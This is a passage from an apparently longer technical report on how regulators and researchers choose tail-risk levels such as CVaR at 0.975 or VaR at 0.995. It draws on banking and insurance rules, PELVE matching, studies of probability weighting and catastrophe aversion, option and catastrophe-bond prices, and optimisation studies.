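Buchak could leave the limit on reasonable caution rough, but regulators need an exact level because every bank and insurer has to know how much capital to hold. Capital is the part of a company's assets that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before customers lose anything. The rules for banks' trading, insurers in the European Union and insurers in Switzerland all base required capital on the tail of the loss distribution, but at different levels and for different reasons.

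### The reasons regulators gave

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) set out a new rule for the securities and derivatives that banks hold for trading. The Committee, an international forum of bank supervisors, had concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that VaR misses tail risk. It replaced VaR at level 0.99 with CVaR at level 0.975, which it said would give a "broadly similar level of risk capture" with steadier results and often less sensitivity to extreme outliers. Because the Committee justified 0.975 by comparing it with 0.99, the new level is only as well founded as the old one.

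Neither 0.99 nor 0.975 is a target for how often banks may fail. Under the old rule, which measured losses over ten trading days, a loss above VaR at level 0.99 should occur in one period out of 100, or about once every four years. The current rule is stricter than its level of 0.975 alone implies, partly because the Committee requires banks to calculate CVaR for the worst 12 months in a record that goes back at least to 2005. If one year in ten is that bad, and the largest losses occur only in such years, CVaR at 0.975 within a bad year equals CVaR at 0.9975 over all years.

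Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, list further safeguards, including a multiplier based on how well the bank's model has predicted its losses. They also found that a common way of estimating CVaR from one year of data roughly doubles the tail fraction the capital corresponds to, so a nominal level of 0.975 works more like 0.95.

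For insurers, the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known as Solvency II, requires enough capital that ruin occurs "no more often than once in every 200 cases" over 12 months. Article 101 translates this failure rate into VaR at level 0.995 over one year. If 200 insurers each held exactly this much capital, one a year would fail on average, and each would have a 14% chance of failing within 30 years. The standard's stated purpose is to promote good risk management and bring the rules into line with existing industry practice.

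Companies that set their own capital targets often start from a credit rating instead. If 0.03% of companies with the desired rating default each year, the matching VaR level is 0.9997.

The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance's *White Paper of the Swiss Solvency Test* (2004) proposed that even in an unlikely situation, "e.g. one with a probability of 1%", an insurer should on average have enough capital for a third party to take over its assets and liabilities. The capital must also cover the third party's own future capital costs. According to Swiss Re's *Methodology and valuation*, the reinsurer measures its total risk for the test as CVaR at 0.99 over one year, then adds the cost of holding capital until the old contracts have run off. The takeover requirement is a reason to average over the tail, since the buyer has to cover the whole shortfall. But it is not a reason to choose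 1% in particular, which the Office gives only as an example of an unlikely situation.

The table's last column gives the capital each rule requires for a normally distributed loss with mean zero, measured in standard deviations of the loss over the rule's own period.

| Rule | Measure | Period | Reason for the level | Capital for a normal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' trading (Basel) | CVaR at 0.975 | 10 days or more | Similar to VaR at 0.99 | 2.34 |
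| Insurers (EU) | VaR at 0.995 | 1 year | Ruin at most once in 200 cases | 2.58 |
| Insurers (Switzerland) | CVaR at 0.99 | 1 year | Enough on average for a takeover | 2.67 |

Under all three rules, the owners lose their capital first. If an insurer's loss exceeds its capital, policyholders may not receive what it promised them unless the owners add money or another insurer takes over the contracts. If a bank's loss exceeds its capital, its creditors and possibly taxpayers bear the rest.

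### Finding the CVaR level that matches an old VaR

A regulator can switch from VaR to CVaR without changing how much capital companies hold by adjusting the tail fraction. *PELVE* (Li and Wang, 2021) defines the factor c by which the tail fraction must be multiplied for CVaR to equal the old VaR. This factor is called PELVE, short for probability equivalent level of VaR and expected shortfall. If the old rule used VaR at 0.99, which has a tail fraction of 1%, the new rule would use CVaR with a tail fraction of c%.

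The factor c is at least 1 because CVaR is never below VaR at the same level. Widening the tail adds milder losses to the average, lowering it until it equals the old VaR. For a normal loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, VaR at 0.99 is 2.326. CVaR is 2.665 with a 1% tail, 2.421 with a 2% tail, 2.338 with a 2.5% tail and 2.326 with a 2.58% tail. So c is about 2.58, and the Basel Committee's factor of 2.5 raises capital by half a per cent. The mean and standard deviation don't affect c because they change VaR and CVaR in the same way.

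For a Pareto loss, the factor has an exact formula. Let x be the smallest possible loss and ξ the tail index, as before. The loss that the company exceeds with probability s is x × s^(−ξ). Averaging this over the worst fraction s of outcomes gives CVaR:

CVaR = (1/s) × ∫ x t^(−ξ) dt = x s^(−ξ) / (1 − ξ), with t running from 0 to s.

If the old tail fraction is ε, the old VaR is x ε^(−ξ), and the new tail fraction is cε. Setting CVaR equal to the old VaR gives

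x (cε)^(−ξ) / (1 − ξ) = x ε^(−ξ), so c^(−ξ) = 1 − ξ and c = (1 − ξ)^(−1/ξ).

x and ε cancel, so the factor does not depend on the old level. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (Assa, Lin and Wang, 2023) gives the same formula for the generalised Pareto family. This family includes the exponential distribution (ξ = 0), for which c is e, about 2.72.

| Loss | Factor c | CVaR level matching VaR at 0.99 | CVaR level matching VaR at 0.995 |
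|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Normal | 2.58 to 2.59 | 0.974 | 0.987 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.25 | 3.16 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.75 | 6.35 | 0.937 | 0.968 |

The heavier the tail, the lower the matching level. VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are, but CVaR does, so when the tail is heavier, CVaR has to average in more of the milder losses to equal VaR. A regulator who used a separate matching level for each kind of loss would therefore defeat the purpose of switching to CVaR.

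The Basel Committee instead uses 0.975 for every bank, so the switch raises capital most where tails are heavy. For a Pareto loss with ξ = 0.5, CVaR at 0.975 is 26% higher than VaR at 0.99. Li and Wang found that c averaged about 3 for individual stocks and about 2.7 for a portfolio with equal amounts in each stock. They concluded that the switch rewards diversification, because it raises capital for single assets and leaves it almost unchanged for well-diversified portfolios. Within the generalised Pareto family, c equals 2.5 only when ξ is about −0.19, which means the loss has a fixed maximum.

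Switching to CVaR at the 0.99 level would have raised capital by 15% for a normal loss and by 100% for a Pareto loss with ξ = 0.5. Li and Wang say that banks would clearly have found this unacceptable. The choice of 0.975 therefore also reflects how large an increase banks would accept.

The factor c also converts a CVaR rule into a failure rate. An insurer that holds capital equal to CVaR at 0.99 is ruined with probability 1%/c, which is about 1 in 260 for a normal loss and 1 in 400 for a Pareto loss with ξ = 0.5. The Swiss rule therefore allows fewer failures than the EU's 1 in 200 for both kinds of loss, and it allows the fewest for the Pareto loss, where failures would be larger.

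The matching level also depends on which measure replaces VaR. *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (Barczy, Nedényi and Sütő, 2022) studies spectral measures whose weights rise within the tail. The second-order version is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from the tail. For an exponential loss, its tail probability must be e^1.5, about 4.5, times that of VaR, so it matches VaR at 0.99 at a level of about 0.955. CVaR at 0.973 requires the same capital for this loss, so the lower level does not make the second-order measure less cautious.

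The method can fail for a single catastrophe. A 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 has a VaR of zero at level 0.99, but its CVaR is at least 5 at every level, so no CVaR level matches. If the probability is 2% instead, VaR at 0.99 is 1,000, and so is CVaR at every level from 0.98 up. Li and Wang prove that a matching level exists only if the expected loss is no greater than the old VaR. That condition usually holds for a portfolio of shares but fails for a rare disaster whose probability is below the old tail fraction.

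### One level for many insurers

Solvency II still uses VaR. Laudagé and Sass (2025), in *PELVE from a Regulatory Perspective*, which they revised in 2026, ask which single CVaR level should replace it when every insurer has a different factor. Their main aim is to keep changes in capital small, since large cuts would make bankruptcies more likely and insurers might be unable to raise a lot of new capital quickly. They compare five methods:

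- **Average factor.** Take a weighted average of the insurers' factors.
- **Smallest factor.** No insurer can reduce its capital.
- **Largest factor.** No insurer has to increase its capital.
- **Least squared change.** Choose the level that minimises the weighted sum of the squared differences between each insurer's new CVaR and old VaR.
- **Unchanged total.** Choose the highest level at which the insurers' CVaRs add up to no more than their old VaRs.

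Suppose two insurers each hold capital of 100 under VaR at 0.995, one with normally distributed losses and the other with Pareto losses with ξ = 0.5. With equal weights, the methods give the following results.

| Method | Factor | CVaR level | Capital, normal losses | Capital, Pareto losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest factor | 2.59 | 0.987 | 100 | 124 |
| Average factor | 3.30 | 0.984 | 97 | 110 |
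| Unchanged total | 3.65 | 0.982 | 95 | 105 |
| Least squared change | 3.88 | 0.981 | 94 | 102 |
| Largest factor | 4.00 | 0.980 | 94 | 100 |

Under every method except the smallest factor, the insurer with the safer losses may cut its capital because the other insurer's losses are more dangerous. The squared-change method comes close to the largest factor because the heavy-tailed insurer's CVaR is much more sensitive to the level, so its change makes up most of the sum.

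Laudagé and Sass tested the methods on six simulated insurers whose sizes came from the balance sheets of German life insurers. In their first model, every insurer's liabilities followed a light-tailed gamma distribution. The six factors were all below 2.72 and differed by at most about 0.1, so apart from the smallest and largest factors, the methods gave almost the same level. They also showed theoretically that almost all the methods give the same factor when losses are jointly normal. When losses share the same heavy tail, all of them approach the Pareto factor as the VaR level approaches 1.

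In the second model, two insurers had lognormal liabilities, two had generalised Pareto liabilities, and the last two were unchanged. The largest insurer, with 56% of all assets, had the heaviest tail, and its factor rose above 4 at high VaR levels. The choice of method now mattered. The squared-change and unchanged-total methods kept the overall change in capital small, but gave lower levels than the average factor did, and the other insurers could cut their capital. Weighting the insurers by their assets made this worse, because the level then followed the largest insurer.

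For a market with such mixed tails, Laudagé and Sass recommend the average factor, with either equal weights or larger weights for smaller insurers. At very high VaR levels, they also recommend the squared-change method with the same kinds of weights. These methods make the insurer with the dangerous tail raise its own capital, although the average factor with equal weights requires substantially more capital overall. Choosing between the methods is therefore partly a decision about which insurers should hold more capital after the switch. All the methods take the old VaR level of 0.995 as given.

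### The regulator's attitude to risk

The regulator's duties may justify a level if matching can't. Mao and Wang (2019), in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, start from the difference between a bank or insurer, which answers mainly to its shareholders, and a regulator, which answers to taxpayers and policyholders. A company can hold less capital by choosing whichever risk has the lower value under the regulator's measure, so the measure should give the lower value to the risk that is safer for society.

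When a company's loss L exceeds its capital K, the excess (L − K)⁺ falls on other people. Suppose one risk has a larger expected excess than another at every possible amount of capital. Mao and Wang argue that the regulator should never require less capital for the risk with the larger excess. They prove that, for any measure that is monotone and translation invariant, this requirement is equivalent to three others:

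- If one risk dominates another under second-order stochastic dominance, the measure never requires more capital for it than for the other.
- Replacing a loss by a forecast that is correct on average never raises its measured risk.
- Two losses that always rise and fall together never need less capital than two losses with the same individual distributions that can offset each other.

VaR can rank risks in the wrong order. At level 0.99, a 2% chance of losing 100 has a VaR of 100, while a 0.9% chance of losing 10,000 has a VaR of zero. Yet the second risk has the larger expected loss in excess of capital, for any amount of capital below 10,000. Under the old Basel rule, a bank would need no capital for it. CVaR at level 0.975 is 80 for the first risk and 3,600 for the second, which is the right order.

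CVaR passes the tests at every level, including level 0, so the tests give a reason to prefer CVaR to VaR but no reason to prefer 0.975 to 0.5. Mao and Wang also describe every measure that passes. Under such a measure, a risk is acceptable if its CVaR, plotted against the level, stays on or below at least one of a set of benchmark curves that the regulator has chosen in advance. Burzoni and colleagues' rule, which sets a separate limit for each level, is the case with a single benchmark curve. A regulator who knows how much harm society would accept could express that as a benchmark, but the duty to protect taxpayers and policyholders doesn't determine the amount.

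### Why one failure in 200 can be acceptable

The EU directive's failure rate comes closest to an independent reason for a level, because the directive states what the level is meant to achieve. The rules also provide for what happens before and after a failure, which makes a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin easier to accept for a company that people rely on for their pensions.

An insurer has to hold capital as well as reserves for its promises to policyholders. Article 77 of *Directive 2009/138/EC* values those reserves at the amount another insurer would require to take over and meet the obligations. The European Union also sets a minimum below the required capital, and the authorities must withdraw an insurer's licence if its capital falls below that minimum and it can't restore it quickly. The Swiss test has similar stages. Falling below the required capital is an early warning, after which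 the supervisor can make the insurer shift to safer assets, raise new money, stop selling policies or transfer some of them to other companies.

Swiss experience had made insurer failure look less severe than it might be. The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance reported that no Swiss insurer had failed in the strict legal sense, because other insurers had always taken over the policies of troubled companies or shareholders had put in more money. It warned that such rescues might not always happen in future.

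A failure rate for each company also doesn't show whether companies fail together. If 200 insurers fail independently, with a probability of 0.5% each, about one fails each year and the others can take over its policies. If all 200 fail together in one year out of 200, every insurer still meets the standard, but none is left to take over the policies. Each insurer's VaR at 0.995 is the same in both cases. Laudagé and Sass also use only each insurer's own distribution. They tried adding up the insurers' positions before calculating the level, but rejected this approach for setting a new rule because in some cases it let every insurer reduce its capital.

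Regulatory practice is therefore evidence that people accept a failure rate of about 1 in 200 a year when owners lose their money first, supervisors intervene early and another company can usually take over. They accepted that rate partly because it was already common in the industry. There is much less support for using it when no third party could make good the loss, as in the worst AI catastrophes. Matching doesn't add support because it only converts an earlier level into a new one, so Basel's 0.975 still depends on whatever reasons there were for 0.99.

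## Levels inferred from human choices and market prices

Regulators took their levels mostly from older rules and industry practice. Researchers have tried to measure how much extra weight people give to unlikely bad outcomes, using gambles, surveys, a driving simulator and market prices. We can convert each measurement into a level. If someone gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 4%, the weight multiplier is 4, which is also CVaR's multiplier at level 0.75.

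### Gambles in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, people state the certain amount they would find as good as a gamble. Their answers depend both on how they value money and on how they weight probabilities, so researchers assume a form for the utility function and attribute the rest to a weighting function w(p). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did this in 1992 with 25 graduate students. Their function is

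w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

which gives w(p) = p when c is 1 and inflates small probabilities more as c falls. *Optimal Investment with Transaction Costs under Cumulative Prospect Theory in Discrete Time* (2015) gives their estimates of c as 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

In 1999, Gonzalez and Wu fitted another curve, w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), to each participant separately. The median participant had δ = 0.77 and γ = 0.44, and the most extreme had δ = 1.19 and γ = 0.27, according to *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025).

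| Fitted curve | Weight on a 1% chance | CVaR level with the same multiplier | Multiplier for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, losses | 4.0% | 0.75 | 72 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 5.5% | 0.82 | 220 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, median | 9.3% | 0.89 | 1,800 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, most extreme | 26% | 0.96 | 28,000 |

The last column is extrapolation. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* reports that nobody has measured these weights for probabilities below 1%. The first and third curves differ by a factor of about 2 at a probability of 1% and by a factor of 24 at one in a million, so for very rare events the choice of formula matters more than the data.

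A larger experiment from 2010 confirms that most people, though not all, distort probabilities. It covered 448 people and almost 18,000 decisions about real money. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) report in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that about 80% of the participants departed significantly from weighting probabilities at face value. For the rest, level 0 may be about right.

People also overweight rare good outcomes, which no spectral measure allows. Under Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, someone with a 99% chance of losing money gives a weight of 5.5% to the 1% chance of escaping, while a spectral measure would give it at most 1%. The same curve gives a 50% chance of a loss a weight of only 45%, so people are less cautious than level 0 about likely losses. An analyst who reads level 0.75 off the table therefore accepts the overweighting of rare losses but dismisses these other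 patterns as mistakes. The experiments give no reason to treat the two differently.

The extra weight may come from uncertainty or perception rather than preference. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) suggests that it appears when a person is less certain about the world than the experimenter is. Suppose the experimenter uses a bell curve and the participant has in mind a curve with the same centre that is 1.5 times as wide. The participant then assigns a probability of about 6% to the experimenter's worst 1% of outcomes, and the same to the best 1%. This produces the observed pattern without any dislike of risk. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) instead traces the pattern to how people mentally represent probabilities. Under the first explanation, the multiplier corrects for uncertain estimates, and an official who has already corrected for them shouldn't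 do so again. Under the second, the multiplier partly measures a limitation of perception.

### Surveys about patients

Surveys about health care ask people to choose on behalf of others. Buchak supports the five-to-one limit on reasonable caution partly with a 1993 study by Erik Nord. *Severity as an independent determinant of the Social Value* (Richardson, McKie and colleagues, 2007) describes the study. Nord asked ten staff members of Norway's National Institute of Public Health to compare improvements on a disability scale from level 1 (no problems with walking) to level 7 (completely bedridden). The participants judged the steps between levels to be about equal in size. The next table shows how many patients would have to improve by one level for their improvements together to be worth as much as saving one person from death and restoring them to health.

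| Improvement | Patients equivalent to one life saved |
|---|---|
| From level 7 to 6 | 15 |
| From level 6 to 5 | 22 |
| From level 5 to 4 | 35 |
| From level 4 to 3 | 54 |
| From level 3 to 2 | 83 |
| From level 2 to 1 | 128 |

A step at the worst end counts 8.5 times as much as a step at the best end. Over three steps the ratio falls to 3.6, since moving 9 patients from 7 to 4 is worth as much as moving 32 from 4 to 1. If we treat the six steps as six equally likely slices of a gamble, the worst slice gets 37% of the weight, or 2.2 times its probability, which corresponds to a tail level of 0.55. This translation is loose because the weights depend on how ill a patient is, not on an outcome's rank among possible outcomes.

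Ten colleagues are also a very small sample, and people in larger surveys disagree widely. Nord, Richardson and others asked Norwegians how many patients they would have to cure to match saving ten lives, if the patients walked with crutches, had occasional light pain and couldn't work. The median answer was 110, but about 9% said ten was enough and 42% said 1,000 or more. When Nord asked 150 Norwegian politicians to choose between helping severely ill patients a little and moderately ill patients considerably, 38% gave priority to the severely ill, 45% would have split the money and 11% chose the moderately ill.

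The largest of these studies gives a lower ratio. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, surveyed 1,101 Dutch adults, of whom 472 passed all the answer-quality checks. Participants compared two programmes for two groups, one expecting 74 years of healthy life and the other 62. Programme A added 7 years for the healthier group and 3 for the less healthy one. Programme B added 3 years for the healthier group and, for the less healthy one, 8 years in the first question and one year fewer in each later question, down to 2.

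The median participant preferred B when it gave the less healthy group 5 years, but preferred A when B gave them only 4. This participant would therefore take 4 years from the healthier group to give the less healthy group about 1.5 more, a ratio of 2.7. The study's preferred formula, in which the weight depends on the level of health, gives 2.6. If we read the 2.7 as the weight of the worse half of outcomes relative to the better half, it corresponds to CVaR at level 0.31 or to a power spectrum with γ of about 1.9. The multipliers for a 1% chance are then 1.5 and 1.9 respectively.

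Surveys disagree even about whether people favour the worse off. Torjusen, Rand and colleagues, in *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off?*, interviewed 606 Norwegians, had each person value a set of health states, and then gave 468 of them choices between patients based on their own values. Larger improvements attracted more support, but a worse starting point didn't, and on average the choices slightly favoured the better off. In another Norwegian survey with 946 usable responses, *Inequality Aversion in Health*, most people would give up some total health for the worse off, but two sets of questions gave different parameter estimates for the same person. A review, *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, reports that most of 19 earlier studies found priority for severe illness, though its size depended heavily on survey design. Together, the surveys give moderate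 support to some extra weight for the worse off, but they can't distinguish a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 5.

### One large accident or many small ones

A 1% chance of 100 deaths and a certainty of one death have the same expected number of deaths, but their CVaRs at level 0.9 are 10 and 1. Every spectral measure other than the expected loss also ranks the first as worse. People who agree with this ranking are averse to catastrophe. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that the public had this aversion, because people seemed to tolerate much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones.

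Most surveys have found the opposite of aversion to catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, participants preferred the more catastrophic risk or gave priority to preventing small accidents. Three showed aversion to catastrophe and three were mixed. In one study of 222 people, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground were worse in separate accidents than in a single accident, while 20% thought the reverse.

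In a 2010 study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated from people's answers that an accident with d deaths counted as d^0.84 accidents with one death each, so one that killed six people counted as about 4.5. No tail level fits these answers if losses are numbers of deaths, because level 0 weighs a death the same in any accident and every higher level gives more weight to deaths in large accidents. An official could still use a higher level by counting each death in a large accident as less than a death in a separate accident, but would then have to defend that scale.

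How much the answers should count depends on the reasons behind them. Some participants seem to want everyone to share the same fate. In a study by Keller and Sarin, a public health officer had a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders. Giving everyone the same dose left each with a 10% risk of death, while giving it all to half of them left that half with a 5% risk and the rest with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, although this makes the number of deaths slightly more variable. The result is evidence about fairness and gives little information about how bad a disaster would be.

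Other explanations suggest that these choices are errors. People may be unable to feel the difference between 100 and 1,000 deaths. Participants in Rheinberger's study also said that an official should answer for many small accidents but treated large ones as chance events. The answers also change with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome in fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the description counted deaths, 78% chose the gamble, compared with 28% when it counted lives saved.

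One of the three averse results came from a Japanese survey about nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, and it suggests that people are more cautious about hazards they dread and can't control. Another came from 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety, who may have had other reasons for caution. In the third, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person to spare 100 people a 1% risk each, but 42 of 53 participants in a later replication preferred the gamble.

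All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. One survey by Cass Sunstein included scenarios with up to 200 million deaths and still found no aversion. Sunstein thinks people neglect very unlikely disasters and that governments should give them more weight than the public does.

### Drivers in a simulator

Researchers can infer a person's risk measure from their actions, without asking questions. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) had ten people follow a car in a driving simulator as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front did nothing, sped up or slowed down, with a 30% probability each, or changed lanes, with a 10% probability.

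The researchers assumed that each driver minimises a coherent risk measure, which is the worst expected loss over a set of alternative probabilities. They searched for the set, and the costs of distance and hard braking, that best explained one minute of driving, then used them to predict a second minute. For all ten drivers, the predictions of the distance between the cars were 3% to 22% better than those of a model that assumes drivers minimise expected cost.

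One cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind the car in front and behaved as if it would brake with a probability of 50% to 85%. The upper figure is 2.8 times the true probability, a ratio that corresponds to CVaR at level 0.65. A second driver gave braking too little weight, and a third was close to risk-neutral.

The experiment can't provide a multiplier for a 1% chance, because its rarest event had a probability of 10%. Suppose the cautious driver uses a spectral measure that gives braking, the worst outcome, a weight of 85%. Because the distortion function must be concave, the weight on a 1% chance is then between 2.8% and 79%, so the multiplier could be anything from 2.8 to 79. The researchers also never told the drivers the probabilities, so a driver who overestimated how often the car would brake would look the same as one who disliked the risk.

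### Prices of bonds and options

Market prices involve real money and larger sums. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest above the safe rate but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. If a bond has a 1% chance each year of losing everything and pays 4 percentage points of extra interest, investors give the disaster a weight of about 4%, which corresponds to a CVaR level of 0.75.

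The same price fits the Wang transform with λ = 0.58, an exponential spectrum with k = 4 and a power curve with γ = 0.70. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, their multipliers are 15, 4 and 64 respectively. A bond price can therefore determine a curve's parameter but not which family to use. The extra interest may also reflect things other than risk aversion, such as the difficulty of selling the bond or doubts about the hurricane model.

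Option prices at different strikes imply a whole weighting function. A put option with a strike of 80 pays the amount by which a share index ends below 80. Someone who buys it and sells a put with a strike of 79 receives 1 if the index ends at 79 or lower and nothing if it ends at 80 or higher. If this pair costs 0.04, ignoring interest, the price implies a weight of about 4% on a fall to 79 or lower. Pairs at other strikes give the weights of smaller and larger falls.

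An analyst finds the multiplier by dividing the weight that option prices imply for a crash by the true probability of a crash, which must be estimated from past prices or a model. If the weight is 4% and the true probability is 1%, the multiplier is 4 and the level is 0.75. If the true probability is 2%, the multiplier is 2 and the level is 0.5. Large crashes are so rare that the record often can't distinguish the two probabilities. Protection also costs more because money is worth more to investors after a crash, when they are poorer. An official who already measures losses in utility would count that effect twice by using a level taken from option prices.

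Neither market can price the worst outcomes. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or to collect.

### When the answers don't settle on one curve

The surveys and experiments give different curves for different people, and sometimes for the same person on different questions. Wu, Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Multistage Robust Average Randomized Spectral Risk Optimization*, treat the spectrum itself as random and minimise the average of the resulting risk measures. This average is easy to compute because it is also a spectral risk measure.

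Suppose half of a person's answers imply level 0.5 and the other half level 0.99. The multipliers are 2 and 100, so the average has a multiplier of 51. For a safeguard that reduces expected loss by 1, as in the earlier example with a loss of 1,000, the person would pay 2 or 100 depending on the day. Using the average would mean paying 51, an amount the person never gave and that comes mostly from the more cautious answers. Wu and colleagues accept that the average is the modeller's choice and doesn't capture the person's true preferences.

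When the analyst doesn't know how often each answer occurs, Wu and colleagues use the frequencies that give the largest average risk among those consistent with the available information. If the answer 0.99 is known only to occur between 30% and 60% of the time, they would use 60%, which raises the multiplier to about 61. Their method also lets the spectrum change between the stages of a long plan, and they tested it on dividing money among assets over time.

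A more cautious approach is to ignore the frequencies and assign each option the highest risk that any plausible curve gives it. This doesn't always favour the safer option. In the earlier choice between two structures, the basic design had a risk of 1,000 under CVaR at 0.99 and 970 under the exponential spectrum with k = 70. The reinforced design had 1,100 and 729. Averaging the two curves gives 985 for the basic design and 915 for the reinforced one, which favours the reinforced design. Taking the higher figure for each gives 1,000 and 1,100, which favours the basic design even though it is less safe.

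### Private attitudes and collective choices

One reason to let this evidence guide public decisions is that the people surveyed would bear the consequences. Buchak's Risk Principle and Pettigrew's version of it both use such evidence. Private and public priorities also agree in some areas. *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* (Wickramasekera et al., 2025) reports a choice experiment in which people valued health outcomes the same way whether they chose for themselves or for society.

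The argument against applying these levels to a collective catastrophe is that the measured choices differ from one in almost every relevant way. A person who loses $100 in a laboratory can earn it back, and someone who faces many small gambles can expect good and bad luck to roughly cancel out. Neither is true of an irreversible disaster that happens to everyone at once. Future generations also can't take part in a survey. Wickramasekera et al. found that personal and social preferences differed on employment and housing, and concluded that personal preferences may not reflect society's priorities.

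The second answer is more convincing for choosing a level, because none of the studies measures attitudes to events nearly as rare or as large as those a high level is supposed to guard against. But the first still means that officials can't justify a high level by claiming that the public is averse to catastrophe, since most surveys have found the reverse. The fitted curves don't support the levels that regulators use either. Even Gonzalez and Wu's most extreme participant had a multiplier of 26 for a 1% chance, while CVaR at 0.975 has a multiplier of 40.

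## Computational studies that vary the level

Researchers in optimisation and machine learning can solve the same problem at different levels to measure what a planner gives up by using one level instead of another. Surveys and regulations don't provide this information. A higher level changes which decision is best, but it also leaves less data for finding that decision, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

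### How quickly CVaR approaches the worst case

Anderson and colleagues worked out how fast CVaR approaches the largest possible loss, M, as the level rises towards 1. Suppose that, for every y close to M, the chance of a loss above y is at least K(M − y)^τ, where K and τ (tau) are positive constants. Then

M − CVaR(α) ≤ τ/(1 + τ) × ((1 − α)/K)^(1/τ).

A larger τ means that losses close to M are rarer, so CVaR approaches M more slowly.

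The example uses a loss between 0 and 1 with density 2 − 2y, so small losses are the most likely. The chance of a loss above y is (1 − y)², so K is 1 and τ is 2. The bound is exact here, and CVaR(α) = 1 − (2/3)√(1 − α). Halving the gap between CVaR and the worst case requires cutting the tail fraction 1 − α to a quarter of its value.

The paper's next example uses the same loss in a decision, where a firm chooses the size x of a project that earns 2x for certain and loses x² times the random loss. The size that minimizes the CVaR of the firm's net loss is 1 divided by the CVaR of the random loss.

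| Level α | CVaR of the random loss | Best project size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.529 | 1.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.789 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.933 | 1.07 |
| 0.999 | 0.979 | 1.02 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1.00 |

The table omits Anderson and colleagues' restriction of x to at most 1, which would make 1 the best size at every level. Moving from the expected loss to level 0.9 cuts the best project size by more than half, and moving from 0.9 to the worst case cuts it by only another fifth. The exact level therefore makes little difference to a firm that is sure it wants at least 0.99.

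CVaR approaches the worst case much more slowly when that case requires several things to go wrong at once. In a project with ten activities whose lengths are independent and triangularly distributed, τ is 20. Making the tail fraction 100 times smaller then closes about a fifth of the remaining gap between CVaR and the worst case, compared with nine tenths in the example above. CVaR at a level of 0.999 can therefore still be far from the worst case.

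### What a sample can show about the tail

These calculations assume that the planner knows the probabilities. Usually the planner has only N observed or simulated outcomes and estimates CVaR at level α by averaging the worst fraction 1 − α of them. At any level of 1 − 1/N or higher, the tail covers at most one observation, so the estimate is the largest loss in the sample. With 100 outcomes, the estimate is the average of the five largest losses at level 0.95, but it is the single largest loss at both 0.99 and 0.999.

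The problem is worse for a rare catastrophe. Suppose it costs C and has a probability of 0.1%, and the planner draws 1,000 outcomes. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no catastrophe, and the estimated CVaR is then zero at every level. If the catastrophe appears once, the estimate at level 0.99 is a tenth of C, which is the true value. At level 0.999 the estimate is C if the catastrophe appears in the sample and zero if it doesn't.

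For smooth distributions, Anderson and colleagues derive how the variance of the estimate depends on the level. If the tail index ξ is below 0.5, the variance in a large sample is roughly proportional to

(1/(1 − 2ξ) + α) × (1 − α)^(−2ξ − 1) / N.

Moving from level 0.975 to 0.99 multiplies the variance of the CVaR estimate by 2.5 for an exponential tail (ξ = 0) and by 4 when ξ is 0.25. The planner would need to increase the number of observations by the same factor to keep the same precision. Higher levels become easier to estimate only when losses have a fixed maximum and plenty of probability close to it (ξ below −0.5). Estimation is another reason for regulators to use a lower level for CVaR than they used for VaR.

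### Reaching a strict goal through a lower level

Anderson and colleagues replace a high level with a lower one and reduce the limit to match. The planner solves the problem at the desired level and calculates the CVaR of that solution at a lower level. The planner then solves the problem again at the lower level, using the calculated CVaR as the new limit.

Anderson and colleagues first tested this on project management. A manager has to complete ten activities one after another and can spend a fixed budget on overtime to shorten them. The manager wants the shortest expected duration while guaranteeing completion within a time limit of 20, but has only 100 past records. The direct solution treats the longest recorded duration of each activity as the longest possible. They generated 10,000 such problems and compared the direct solution with the indirect CVaR approach at levels from 0.98 down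 to 0.90.

The indirect approach did better on all three criteria. The chance of exceeding the limit improved as the level fell to 0.94 and stayed better down to 0.90. The expected duration and the distance from the true optimal plan kept improving down to 0.90.

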